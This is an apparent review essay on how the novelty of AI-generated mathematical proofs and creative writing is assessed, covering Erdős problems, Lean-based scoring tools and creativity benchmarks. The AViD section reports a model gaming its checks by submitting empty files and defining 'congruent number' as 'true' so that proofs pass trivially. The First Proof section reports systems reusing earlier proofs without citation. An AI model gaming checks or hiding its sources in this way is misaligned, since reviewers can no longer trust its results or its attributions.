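Much of the practical experience with checking whether a machine-made proof is new comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left behind more than a thousand conjectures. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in early 2023 because, as Quanta Magazine reports, he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. Listing a problem as open on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

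A problem's being listed as open is a fairly weak guarantee that a proof of it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems that already had solutions in the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that about 100 problems had moved to "solved" with AI's help by February 2026, mostly through literature searches. Google's Gemini found the answer to Problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

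The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the problems. It sorts solutions into three groups: those for which nobody has found earlier literature, those where people knew of it beforehand, and those where someone found it afterwards. Jiang and colleagues count 37 problems in the second group and 24 in the third as of 30 June 2026.

Those 24 entries are the most informative, because each solution could have passed for new until somebody found its source. Finding a source usually settles whether a solution is new, but a solution with no known source is only provisionally new, since a better search may find one. The entry then changes category, so the number of apparently new solutions can fall without any change to the proofs.

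### Problem 397 and Problem 728

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that one of the problems, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Few people would look there for the answer to a research problem, and a search for Erdős's name would probably have missed it.

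Problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. There are easy examples if a and b can be as large as you like, and the website's wording didn't make clear what Erdős had meant to exclude. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto, who was running the two AI systems, announced a proof on 4 January that settled only one reading of the question. Other users of the site then agreed on the intended reading, and the systems produced a proof of that version by 6 January.

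Mathematicians had to agree on what the problem asked before anyone could check whether it had already been solved, because an earlier paper might have answered one reading and not the other. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, then searched the literature and found none. The problem became the first on the site that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI alone.

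The method was less new than the result. The proof reduces the problem to showing that one binomial coefficient divides another, (2m)!/(m! × m!). By a known theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries, or that lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of a prime. These values can't fill the range, so a suitable m must exist.

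Carl Pomerance had used carries in much the same way in an earlier paper on related questions. Sothanaphan points out that Pomerance's theorem concerned a fixed distance from n, while the AI's proof lets the distance grow with n and deals with a more complicated divisor. But when people on the site asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on 11 January that a similar result should follow by modifying his older argument with one extra lemma, which was identical to a lemma in the AI's proof. His note then proved a slightly stronger version of the general theorem that Sothanaphan had extracted from the AI's proof.

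KoishiChan's search therefore gave the right result for the theorem but couldn't have settled the question about the technique. AI systems then solved Problems 729 and 401 within days, and people noticed that modified versions of the same argument would solve both.

### How often the answer is already in print

Two large screenings show how common each outcome is, which single cases can't. A Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, an agent that writes and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős conjectures that the website listed as open. It resolved 13, of which eight had earlier solutions and five seemed new. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems. The lower figure may reflect a different counting rule or a source found later.

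*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports on an AI pipeline that attempted open questions in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. The pipeline labelled 126 of its attempts as full solutions. It also found 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 116 whose answers followed from published results, so about two-thirds of these answers were already available. The true share could be higher because the literature searches were not exhaustive, and the paper calls its claims of novelty provisional.

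The 116 implied answers show why searching for theorems is hard. A published theorem about every space of some kind can answer a question about one such space without mentioning that space or the question. Finding such an answer requires working out what each theorem implies as well as what it states.

Researchers can lower the risk of missing an earlier proof by choosing problems that many people have studied. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that Bloom helped create, contains 68 open problems, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, with proofs in Lean, while four other models solved none.

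People and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by the time Epoch AI (2026) listed the solutions and compared the solutions' dates with the models' training cutoffs. The latest cutoff was June 2026, before any of the solutions, so no model could have learned one of them in training. This check works well against leaked answers, but it can't rule out an older solution that nobody has noticed, as happened with Problem 397.

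### Problems that nobody has published

First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, tried to avoid the need to search for earlier proofs. For its first round, in February 2026, they released ten lemmas from their own unpublished research. Experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. As far as the mathematicians knew, there were no published solutions to these exact problems for a model to copy, but it could still adapt a proof of something similar.

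*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes the organisers' June 2026 report on the second round, in which judges found that some machine-made proofs were not new. The systems did better on problems that resembled a published result. In several cases, they solved the problem by translating an earlier proof, keeping its terminology and notation line by line without citing it. A human reviewer would have flagged this as plagiarism.

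These proofs show that a new statement can have a proof taken from earlier work. They are much clearer cases than the disguised research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi collected, because a judge can match two proofs step by step. Jiang and colleagues report that the third round scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition.

Even a complete search of the published literature can't show whether a proof draws on unpublished work. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all of them. Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. Settling that question would take evidence about what the model was trained on or given.

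### A new result from known ideas

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the number stays below n raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

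The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. In one worked version of the proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture. The result was clearly new, since most experts had believed the opposite.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, simplified the proof and traced its ingredients. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system made by adding solutions of equations to the fractions. Will Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation, taking more and more points from another number field, gives the same bound whichever field you choose, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields.

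The model tried a sequence in which the size of the region stayed fixed while the degree of the field, which measures how complicated the field is, grew without limit. The nine mathematicians call this a novel ingredient. The fields themselves came from a well-known construction by Golod and Shafarevich. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published stronger versions than the proof needed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting step like the one that produces the unit distances. Lenstra had used the same kind of growing fields to build codes, though for a problem that naturally has many dimensions.

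The mathematicians judged this mixture differently. Bloom regards the construction as a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether it improves our understanding of discrete geometry. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, but that they had no particular reason to look. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one, using fields of bounded degree, and failed. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

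To make the disagreement more precise, W. T. Gowers suggests measuring a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is about 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. For this proof, the hints might include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the hints would be fairly short, and shorter than those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, which used several surprising ideas.

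Gowers says this is speculation, and the answer depends on which experts you choose. But this approach measures novelty by how far a proof is from what experts can already do, which suits techniques much better than a yes-or-no search does. Gowers still would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

Wood also objects that OpenAI's paper didn't properly cite the closely related ideas. If a person had written it, mathematicians would have assumed that the author had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that is "familiar" with all the earlier work. Victor Wang adds that the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work. A reader couldn't learn this from the theorem, which is about points in a plane and doesn't mention number fields.

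### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The result was known to be new without a literature search, because mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 150 years and a published one would have been famous.

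Whether the method is new is a separate question, and it is hard to answer from what Alpöge released. Liu describes a Lean file of about 17 million lines and a short explanatory note, and adds that the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The unit distance proof fits in a few pages, so specialists could recognise each step and name the papers it resembled. Nobody can read 17 million lines that way, and even the version that followed five days later has 76,000. Any verdict on the method will probably depend on how well people can explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

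### Scoring how unusual a proof is

A Lean proof does have one advantage over an ordinary one, because software can list exactly which existing results it uses. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, uses such lists to score how unusual a proof was when somebody added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The method has four steps:

1. List the results that the proof uses, drop the routine ones, and replace recent results with the older ones they rest on. Group what remains into families, for instance by the part of the library they belong to.
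2. Take a copy of Mathlib from before the quarter in which the proof appeared, and find the 32 theorems with the most similar statements.
3. Estimate the probability q that a proof of such a theorem would use each family. For the branch of mathematics that Somani tested, topology, 90% of the weight goes to what the 32 similar theorems used.
4. Add up −log q over the families in the proof, with a weight w for each.

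In symbols, the score is

S = w₁ × (−log q₁) + w₂ × (−log q₂) + …

Suppose a proof uses two families, each with a weight of 1. If their probabilities are 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, the score is about 5.3 using natural logarithms. If the second probability is 1 in 1,000 instead, the score rises to about 9.2. The unit distance proof would probably score high, since theorems about points in a plane rarely need towers of number fields.

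Somani asked topologists which of two proofs took the less standard route, and compared the majority choice with PriorProof's scores on 76 pairs. The scores agreed with the majority on 53 pairs (70%), where guessing would give 50%. The best language-model judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed on 60, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini also changed its answer on 17 of 100 questions when Somani ran it again. PriorProof's scores could change too if somebody rebuilt it from scratch, because Somani didn't fix the random choices in training the model that finds similar theorems.

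There were only three topologists, and even they were unanimous on just 49 pairs. Somani had excluded a fourth, who typically spent about seven seconds on each question. PriorProof did better when the two scores were far apart, agreeing on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest gaps and 12 of the 19 with the smallest.

Somani writes that PriorProof is "not an originality detector". An awkward proof can use strange results needlessly, and anyone could raise a score by adding irrelevant ones. Machine-made proofs may be especially prone to such detours. The score also misses new definitions and surprising connections between two familiar families. It shares a weakness with n-gram novelty, which can't distinguish a fresh image from a mistake, although Lean has at least ruled out mistakes in the proofs.

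### Checking a theorem against the literature

AViD, a program by Porto, tries to automate the whole judgement, from a mathematical paper to a verdict on each theorem:

1. Software extracts the theorems, and a language model translates each one into Lean.
2. Lean's automatic tactics try to prove the statement, mostly with ten seconds each. If one succeeds, the verdict is that the theorem is trivial.
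3. Otherwise the program searches Mathlib. If the theorem is there, it compares the two proofs by the results they use. The distance is 1 minus the number of shared results divided by the number that appear in either proof, and a distance above 0.5 counts as a new proof of a known theorem.
4. If Mathlib has no match, the program searches two indexes of theorems in ordinary language, TheoremSearch with 9.2 million statements and Matlas with 8.07 million. It ignores the paper itself and anything published later.
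5. An LLM judge compares the candidates with the theorem. An equivalent statement means that the theorem is known, and a more general or more specific one goes to a person for review. If the judge finds neither, the verdict is that the theorem is new.

The program found 18 different results across two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the proofs shared 5 of them. This gave a distance of 0.72, so the program correctly treated the proofs as different. But it failed to distinguish Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, because both translations just cited the same theorem in Mathlib. In the tests on real papers, the model translated only the statements, so the program did not compare the proofs.

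For those tests, Porto chose known duplicates, papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had already proved the result. The study compared five of them with five ordinary papers. The model translated seven of the ten, including four of the withdrawn papers. Those four translations were faithful, but the program didn't find an earlier source for any of them.

The search missed the sources, which included work by Hardy and Littlewood from around 1928, because they weren't in the indexes, so a better similarity score or a better judge wouldn't help. Porto then searched both indexes by exact name for the twelve earlier works that authors had named in their withdrawal notices. None of them was there, even though Matlas covers journals back to 1826. People who unknowingly prove an old theorem again are often repeating a classical result from before online preprints, which is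 where the indexes are weakest.

The translations of the three ordinary papers compiled in Lean but didn't match the originals. One stated only half of an "if and only if" theorem. Earlier in development, the model had submitted empty files, which compile without errors. After Porto required a real definition, the model defined "congruent number" (the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions) as "true". With that definition, every number is congruent, so Lean could prove a deep theorem about congruent numbers at once, and the program would call it trivial. Porto added a check after each such failure, but the next failure got past it. Porto concludes that people still have to read the translations.

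Large laboratories face the same difficulty. Liu notes that when OpenAI released a Lean proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, mathematicians disputed who deserved credit and whether the formal statement accurately expressed the informal one.

AViD also can't establish which of two results came first if they appeared days apart, because it often has only the month of publication. This matters more as AI speeds up mathematics. After Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, further counterexamples in higher dimensions circulated within days.

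## How do models' outputs compare with people's and with one another's?

Researchers can judge how new a story or a list of ideas is by comparing it with the answers that people and models give to the same task. Mathematicians, by contrast, have to search everything already published to show that a theorem is new. Psychologists have compared people's answers this way for decades, so many studies of language models borrowed their tests.

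### Two tests made for people

In the Alternative Uses Task, a person lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as an ordinary answer and using the brick as a paperweight as a more creative one.

The test is poorly suited to chatbots. Human raters usually score the answers, which is slow and subjective, and a model's training data may include published answers for the same few objects. Some scoring schemes also reward the number of ideas, which is a poor measure for software that can keep listing them. Earlier results conflict. People outscored an early GPT model in one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outscored people on average in another, and a third found little difference.

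The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. In the usual version, software takes the first seven valid words, looks up an embedding for each, and computes

score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all 21 pairs

A list of three words has three pairs. Suppose "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, "cat" and "thimble" 0.1, and "dog" and "thimble" 0.2. The distances are 20, 90 and 80, which average to a score of 63. If "treaty" replaces "dog" and has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the other words, the score rises to 93. Real scores mostly fall between 50 and 100. Psychologists trust the test because people who do well on it tend to do well on other creativity tests, including the Alternative Uses Task.

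### 100,000 people and the models

The largest comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, January 2026), which used the word lists of 100,000 English speakers and 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's GeminiPro did about as well as people. GPT-4-turbo scored well below the older GPT-4.

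A further comparison included more models, released up to June 2025. Several scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth.

Although the top half of people averaged higher than every model, about 22 of every 50 people in that half scored below GPT-4 at its highest temperature setting. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at that setting, which was higher than 72% of individual people's scores. That is still below the top half's average because, in a bell-shaped distribution, that average lies at about the 79th percentile. Jay Olson, who devised the test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "a big chunk of people" can outperform the models, which fits the remaining 28%.

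The human average also depends on who takes the test. Zhuo and colleagues pooled 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86, while the 293 writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024) averaged 77.24. A model that scored 79 would be below the first average and above the second.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 35 models, larger ones scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. They call this "diminishing returns", though their fitted curve turns down. It peaks at roughly 95 billion parameters and is about three points lower at a trillion, assuming they counted parameters in billions (the only unit that gives sensible scores). This is weak evidence that the largest models are worse, because the fitted curve is quadratic and so has to turn somewhere,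 and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates. But the results give no reason to expect that size alone will take models past the best people.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested longer writing, scoring haikus and film synopses by the average distance between the words in each text. The human texts scored higher than GPT-4's. But the people who post haikus on a poetry website probably write better than average. The human haikus also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject, so some of their lead may have come from ignoring the rules, which can raise a distance score without making a poem more creative.

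### Random words score higher

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* compared models' test scores with those of 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. No family of models outscored the random lists at any temperature. Most families scored higher when the prompt told them to maximise their score on the test.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had tried to rule out arbitrary answers by asking models for "a list of 10 words" with no further instructions. Those lists scored lower, which shows that the models followed the instruction to choose different words. The lower scores don't show that a high score requires creativity, which the random lists give reason to doubt.

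The random lists had an unfair advantage because WordNet contains many technical words, which the test forbids, and rare words tend to look distant from everything else. The researchers switched to embeddings that are less sensitive to rarity, though this probably didn't remove the advantage completely. But the objection to the test still holds, because the scoring software doesn't penalise technical words.

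The test can be a reasonable measure of creativity in people but a poor one in software. People have to search their memory for unrelated words, and how well they do this seems to indicate something about how they think. A program can pick words from a list without searching this way, so its score may not be related to other kinds of creativity, even though psychologists have found that people's scores are.

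*Beyond Divergent Creativity* therefore adds a cue word. A model has to name ten nouns that differ from one another but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began with "fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate". The software still scores novelty by the distances between the words, and it scores appropriateness by how close they are to the cue. A model is ranked on novelty only if its words fit the cues better than random nouns do, by a statistically significant margin.

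Which models do best depends on the cue. Smaller, faster models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally score higher for novelty than more advanced ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, which choose words closer to the cue and so closer to one another. The researchers suspect that post-training makes advanced models more cautious, but they didn't test this.

The entry requirement is very lenient because, over 539 cues, even a small lead over random nouns is statistically clear. Every model passed, and at the middle temperature the one that fitted the cues least well was about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of random nouns. A list of six random words and one that fitted as well as that model's would keep about a seventh of that lead, or 0.35 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, that would be enough to pass, and the random words would probably put the list at the top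 of the ranking. The new test is an improvement, but lists that fit their cues well still get no more credit than lists that barely fit.

The comparison with people is too limited to show which models are more humanlike. It used 99 word lists from 11 people, mostly native Dutch speakers. People given the same cue agreed somewhat on how closely the words should fit it, but hardly at all on how varied the words should be.

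### Counting distinct answers

Some other models also repeat the same word from list to list, as GPT-5.4 does with "quasar". "Ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4%.

*NoveltyBench* measures this kind of sameness directly by giving a model the same prompt many times and counting the distinct answers. Some of its prompts ask for something random, such as a roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. A model that always answers 14 has given only one distinct answer, even though 14 is a valid roll.

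With longer answers, someone has to decide which ones count as distinct. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the benchmark's creators had people label 1,100 pairs of answers. A classifier then sorts each new answer into an existing group or starts a new one, and the number of groups is the number of distinct answers. Two answers are meant to share a group if someone who had read one would gain nothing from the other.

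A second score accounts for the quality of the answers and the user's patience. After each answer, an imaginary user asks for another with a fixed probability, say 0.8, so the third answer counts for 0.64 and the fifth for about 0.41. A repeat counts for nothing. Suppose a model gives five equally good answers that fall into the groups A, A, B, A, C. It scores 1 + 0.64 + 0.41, which is 61% of the maximum. If it gave the same answers in the order A, B, C, A, A, it would score 73%, because the user would reach the distinct answers sooner.

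In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models and found that their answers to the same prompt varied much less than human writers' answers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. This doesn't contradict larger models' better scores on the word-list test, which measures variety within one answer rather than between answers. Albalak and colleagues later ran the benchmark on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its 64 answers to each prompt fell into about 18 groups on average.

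### How alike are the models?

Jiang and colleagues argue that people can't get variety by switching models, because different models give similar answers. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, repeating each request 50 times per model. Individual models often repeated themselves: in 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

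Some of the matches are word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Jiang and colleagues' baseline comes from randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, and they say in the current version of their paper that it isn't matched. A better comparison is the similarity of about 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. The lowest average similarity between models is close to that level, so the evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

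Schaeffer's team explains only part of the similarity. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original data, even though the original data came from a sampling method meant to increase variety. So answers are more alike than the shared prompt requires, but by a factor of two or three, not the much larger margin that a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

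The number of models that wrote the most similar answers is also hard to interpret. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models and found that about eight models had written the 50 most alike. That falls between two extremes. The number would be close to 1 if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, because 50 answers drawn at random would come from about that many models.

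Without a human baseline, even identical answers from models are poor evidence of a problem, since most English speakers would complete "as busy as a" with "bee".

The river metaphor is the best-known example of sameness, but it is an extreme one. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, and answers about "time" were among the least varied. Describing the model in the prompt as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas hardly changed, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over the same ideas.

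### Why one answer can look original and a thousand don't

Doshi and Hauser's experiment shows both effects in the same set of stories. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories without knowing who had received help.

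Access to up to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%, compared with those of people working alone. Usefulness here meant how suitable and publishable a story seemed. Writers who had scored low on the word-list test gained the most, and their stories caught up with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of all the other stories in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points out of 100 for writers offered one idea and by 0.72 for those offered up to five. They describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among unaided stories, which makes them sound larger than they are. The range is also an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends on only the two most extreme stories. The direction of the effect is more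 convincing than its size. The aided stories were also about four points closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they were offered.

The higher novelty ratings and the greater similarity are compatible because the two measures use different reference sets. A rater compared a story with whatever they had read before, plus at most five others from the experiment. The embedding-based measure compared it with every other story in its group. Even if GPT-4 gave a hundred writers similar ideas, each story could still seem new to someone who read only that one.

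If 70% of GPT-4's lists contain "microscope", two users who each ask once have a 49% chance of both getting it. "Car" appears in 1.4% of people's lists, so the chance that two strangers both write it is about 1 in 5,000. The word-list test doesn't measure this repetition, and it would give a list containing "microscope" and "elephant" the same high score on its five-hundredth appearance as on its first.

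This comparison is a little unfair, because sampling GPT-4 500 times is like asking one person the same question 500 times when they forget each answer, and anyone might repeat themselves under those conditions. But it is a good model of how people use chatbots, since millions of them put similar requests to the same few systems. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reduced the overlap between GPT-4's lists by raising its temperature. The lists' average score also rose, so the high score didn't come from one good list that the model had learned to repeat.

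Albalak and colleagues deal with the problem by defining creativity for a whole system as well as for a single response. They call a system creative if it reliably produces creative responses that differ from one another. They measure this by discarding every response that is poor or too close to the reference set, then counting the distinct groups among the rest. Several training methods are designed to raise such scores.

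### Scoring a story feature by feature

Two stories can have the same plot in different settings, and a single similarity score doesn't show which part they share. *GENIE*, from June 2026, gives each story a separate score for characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions about each writing prompt, about 17 on average, and assigns each question to one feature. "Where does the story take place?" would belong to setting.
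2. A model answers the questions for the story being tested and for the stories in the population that share its prompt, about 68 of the 3,404.
3. An LLM judge rates how different the story's answer is from each answer in the population. Averaging these ratings gives a score for the question.
4. Averaging over a feature's questions gives the story's score for that feature.

Suppose a story is set in a lighthouse, as are two of the four stories in the population. If the ratings are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the story scores 0.5 on the question about location. If it scores 0.9 on a question about the historical period, its setting score is 0.7.

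To test the method, the researchers had a language model edit 100 stories, changing one feature at a time. One edit moved a story to a glass factory inside a dormant volcano, and another had the canned goods narrate it collectively. They also had a model paraphrase each story without changing its content. A good measure of novel content should give different scores after the edits but not after the paraphrases.

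They computed five older scores for the same stories, all with *GENIE*'s population as the reference set. The table gives the average change in each score, divided by how much the scores normally vary, so 0 means no change and 1 is a large change. Compression measures how much adding a story increases the population's compressed size. *LitBench* uses a model trained to predict which stories readers prefer.

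| Score | New plot | New setting | New style | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GENIE*, for the edited feature | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| *NoveltyBench* grouping | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Compression | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 1.25 |
| *LitBench* | −0.33 | −0.48 | −1.53 | −0.94 |

A paraphrase raised the Creativity Index more than a new plot did. This is expected because the index scores wording, but it means anyone can make an old story look more original by having a chatbot reword it. The *NoveltyBench* classifier was also more sensitive to paraphrases than to any of the edits. It was built for short answers, so its counts are probably more reliable for dice rolls than for stories.

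The researchers describe embedding distance as unaffected by paraphrasing, but a paraphrase changed it twice as much as a new plot did. *LitBench* scores fell after every kind of change, presumably because the forced edits made the stories worse, so *LitBench* is measuring quality or something close to it.

*GENIE* passes its own test, but the test has limits. Its features overlap, so changing the plot or the narrator usually altered other parts of the story. When the edit was to characters or style, the score for some other feature changed the most. Human annotators checked the questions and the judge's similarity ratings, but nobody asked readers whether stories with high scores seemed new.

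These scores also depend on the population of stories used for comparison. When models produced several stories at once and estimated how likely each one was, their stories scored slightly higher than usual, by up to 0.04 for setting. But those stories averaged 98 words, compared with about 490 in the population, so part of the gain may reflect the difference in length. And because 21 models wrote the entire population, a high score means that a story is unlike what those models write. A plot common in published fiction would score as novel if the models happened not to use it.

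## Does making models more novel make their output worse?

Pushing a given model to be more novel often makes its output worse, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the method, and better models can produce output that is both more novel and of higher quality. Rare names, stray synonyms and random words all raise a novelty score, and they usually make a text worse. Some researchers have concluded that novelty must mathematically reduce quality, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

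### A ceiling of 0.25

In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published an argument that language models have a fixed creative limit. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains how it works. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. A language model picks each word according to its probability p, so Cropley uses p as the word's effectiveness and 1 − p as its novelty:

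creativity = p × (1 − p)

After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is probable, so it fits well but surprises nobody. "Growling cloud" is surprising but makes no sense. If a word with probability p is scored as p(1 − p), a word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.09, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 0.01. The score peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5, because p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

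Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. In a press release from his employer, the University of South Australia (2025), he says that an LLM "never will" produce something truly original and effective, though skilled people occasionally can.

The algebra is correct, but p is a poor measure of how well a word works. Suppose 50 nouns would finish the cat sentence equally well and the model gives each a probability of 2%. Each would have an effectiveness of 0.02. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, every additional good word would lower the measured effectiveness of the others.

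The formula also gives absurd results for longer texts, because any full-length book would score almost zero. If each word of a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.001, so its effectiveness and creativity are also about 0.001.

The formula isn't specific to machines, either. A word that a person writes also has a probability, so it can't score above 0.25. Simonton's formula for creativity also contains 1 − p, but multiplies it by a separate measure of usefulness. An idea with a probability of 0.01 and a usefulness of 0.9 gets 0.89 from those two factors. Cropley's formula has a ceiling of 0.25 only because it uses p as the measure of usefulness.

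A model can also assign a high probability to a word its readers don't expect. Once Claude had planned to end its couplet with "rabbit", that word was presumably likely, though a reader might not have expected it. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was both correct and new, a combination Cropley thinks a language model can't achieve.

The argument holds fairly well when a model gets its novelty only by drawing less likely words. That may be why the OLMo models' rarer phrases in *Death of the Novel(ty)* tended to fit less well. Dolan notes that Cropley assumes simple ways of choosing words and treats novelty as the plain inverse of effectiveness. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports that many experts think the quality of AI's output depends on the quality of its input, and expect the comparison with people to change as AI improves.

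### A limit that depends on the field

Lav Varshney, an engineering theorist, had proposed a more careful limit in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019). The paper measures quality with a separate function, so an idea can be both rare and good. It measures novelty as Bayesian surprise, which is how much adding a new work changes the statistics of the existing ones. The theorems describe the most novelty possible at each level of quality. The resulting curve resembles one in information theory that shows the most data a channel can carry with a given amount of a limited resource, such as transmitter power.

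The curve depends on how mature the field is, because it is harder to change the overall picture by adding to a large body of work. Suppose a collection has nine recipes, and a tenth uses a main ingredient that none of them has. One way of computing the surprise gives log(10/9), or about 0.105. If the collection had 999 recipes, the same addition would give log(1000/999), or about 0.001.

A system well inside Varshney's limit could improve its novelty and quality together, so the theorems don't show that today's models have to give up one to get the other. The theorems may be more relevant to the difficulty of judging very creative work. In CSL's *Lav Varshney featured in 2017 World Science Festival* (2017), a university news item, Varshney says that increasing both novelty and quality brings more and more noise, which makes it harder to tell how new or how good something is.

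Schapiro, Gladstone, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, looked for a trade-off between novelty and utility in trained models. They built an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links and trained models to memorise the links. They then asked the models for a path between two distant concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. A path scored higher for novelty if it was longer or used rarer labels. Its utility was zero if it broke any rule about which labels to use or avoid, and otherwise rose with the number of rules. Creativity was novelty multiplied by utility.

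Larger models did better. But as the prompts became harder, models failed more often by breaking rules than by giving unoriginal paths, and the trade-off persisted at larger sizes. Schapiro and colleagues suggest the trade-off may explain why language models propose research ideas that are novel but impractical, and they doubt the long-term creative potential of current designs.

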